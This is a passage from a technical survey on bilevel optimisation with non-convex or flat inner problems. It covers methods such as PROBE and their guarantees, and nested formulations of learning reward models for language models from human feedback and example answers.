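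Cao and colleagues therefore look for a nearby point where the inner gradient is small and some multiple of it nearly cancels the outer gradient. In this example, $y=-0.01$ qualifies, with a multiplier of 100. They prove that when the inner loss does not depend on $x$, as here, a gradient method finds such a point even if both losses are non-convex. Bringing both squared errors to at most $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, or 10,000 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The result is only a stationary point, though, and a maximum of the inner loss can satisfy both conditions.

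Another fix is to follow one local minimum as $x$ changes and define the outer function using that minimum alone. This works as long as the Hessian of the inner loss stays invertible at every inner stationary point, since the number of stationary points then stays constant and each traces a smooth path. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*, show that this assumption is stronger than it looks. If the inner loss is $y^4-2y^2$ at $x=0$ and $y^2$ at $x=1$, it has three stationary points at $x=0$ and one at $x=1$. Two of them must merge or vanish in between, and a small change to the loss cannot prevent this.

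A small change to the inner loss can only alter how the branches meet. Adding $0.01y$ to Zhang and colleagues' inner loss leaves one minimum that exists for every $x$ and moves smoothly as $x$ changes, and a second that exists only for $x$ above about 0.088. An inner model at the second minimum has to jump to the first when $x$ falls below this value.

Jiang and colleagues allow the jumps but redefine the problem. They argue that requiring a global minimum assumes the inner player has unlimited computing power, so they define its reply as whatever a fixed algorithm finds from a fixed starting point. This gives one reply for each $x$, and averaging the outer function over small random changes in $x$ smooths out the jumps. On non-convex min-max problems, their method converged from every random start, while gradient descent-ascent sometimes cycled. But changing the inner algorithm's starting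 point can change the outer function and its solution.

Zhang and colleagues instead require second-order stationarity, which means the inner gradient must be zero and the inner loss must not curve downwards in any direction. This excludes $(2,0)$, where the inner curvature is $-2$. Their method, PROBE, repeats three steps.

1. Run gradient descent on the inner loss. When the gradient becomes small, add a random kick and continue. If the loss then falls noticeably, the point was not a minimum; otherwise accept it.
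2. Solve $(f_{yy}+\mu I)\,v=F_y$ by conjugate gradient. The small constant $\mu$ keeps the matrix invertible.
3. Move $x$ along the resulting approximate hypergradient, and reduce $\mu$.

After $T$ outer steps, the regularised hypergradient at the best point found has a squared norm of order $T^{-2/5}$, with high probability. However, the number of inner steps grows with the outer step $t$, at a rate of about $t^{8/5}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

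| Outer steps $T$ | Error $T^{-2/5}$ | Inner steps in the last round | Inner steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 63,000 | 24 million |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 100 million | 4 trillion |

PROBE is therefore a double-loop method, and the theorem does not cover updating both models together. The theorem also assumes that gradients are exact and that saddle points curve downwards in at least one direction. The accepted inner point may be only a local minimum, and if the curvature there is close to zero, the regularised hypergradient can be far from the true one.

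### Flat inner problems

Convexity alone does not make the inner problem safe. Consider the loss

$$f=xy+\tfrac12\max(|y|-1,\,0)^2 ,$$

which is smooth and convex in $y$. For $x>0$ the best response is $-(1+x)$, and for $x<0$ it is $1-x$. At $x=0$ every $y$ between $-1$ and 1 is optimal. With $F=y$, the outer function jumps from about 1 to about $-1$ as $x$ passes through 0. At $x=0.001$ the inner gradient between $-1$ and 1 is only 0.001, so crossing that interval with a step size of 0.1 takes 20,000 steps. The closer $x$ is to 0, the longer it takes, and no fixed time-scale ratio is large enough for every $x$.

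Chen, Xu and Zhang (2024) proved in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* that when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex, finding even an approximate stationary point of the outer function can be intractable for a broad class of gradient methods. Unlike the min-max lower bounds in the previous section, this result does not require a non-convex inner problem.

Lee and colleagues identify two steps where their proof fails for such problems. The outer function may have no gradient, and a small inner gradient no longer means that $y$ is near a best response. The second step still holds if the distance from $y$ to the nearest best response is at most a constant times the norm of the inner gradient, but the required time-scale ratio then grows with the square of that constant. No such constant exists in the example above.

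Adding a quadratic penalty to the inner loss restores strong convexity but changes the problem. A weaker penalty changes it less but requires a faster inner model. When Lee and colleagues reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.02 on two small data-cleaning tasks, theory predicted that the required ratio would rise by a factor of 6.25, the square of the 2.5-fold reduction in the penalty. The thresholds computed from the measured curvature rose by a factor of 5.8 to 6.0.

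### Learning from human feedback

Language models usually learn from human feedback in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly without straying too far from its original behaviour. With a fixed set of comparisons, the first stage does not depend on the second, so the problem is not nested. It becomes nested if people compare answers from the language model being trained, because changing the reward model then changes which answers they see.

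Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) study another nested version in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, which learns a reward from example answers written by people. The outer problem is to choose the reward $r_x$ whose best policy is most likely to produce those answers. The inner problem is to find that policy,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_x(a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

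where $\pi_0$ is the original model and the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it. Like the optimal discriminator of a GAN, the best response has a closed form:

$$\pi^*_x(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{r_x(a)/\beta}.$$

Every reward therefore has exactly one best policy, so the nested problem is well defined. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original model gives the first 10% of the time while people give it 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the outer optimum sets the reward for the first answer $\log36\approx3.6$ higher than the reward for the second, which makes the policy match the human 80%. If the reward model is flexible enough, the solution reproduces the human frequencies, as ordinary imitation would. Any advantage over imitation has to come from limits on the reward model or on the data.

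Li, Zeng and colleagues prove that their method converges to a stationary point of the outer problem. When the reward is linear in its parameters and the policy is the exact best response, the outer problem is convex, so any stationary point is optimal. This guarantee does not hold for a neural reward model. The inner problem has a unique solution only when the optimisation is over the policy's probabilities. It is non-convex in a language model's weights, and many weight settings can produce the same policy.

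Zhang and colleagues tested PROBE on a related problem with a three-billion-parameter language model. The outer variables are the weights on several sets of training answers of different quality. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted mixture, and the outer loss is the model's error on separate validation answers. The data came from HelpSteer, a collection of answers with human ratings. Over five runs, PROBE reached a lower outer loss than four other methods in the same computing time, and two of those methods did not converge.

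Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to escaping saddle points. When they removed the random kicks, the outer loss rose but the inner loss appeared to fall. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation, since escaping an inner saddle point should lower the inner loss. The kicks may instead have led to a different inner solution that does better on the validation answers.
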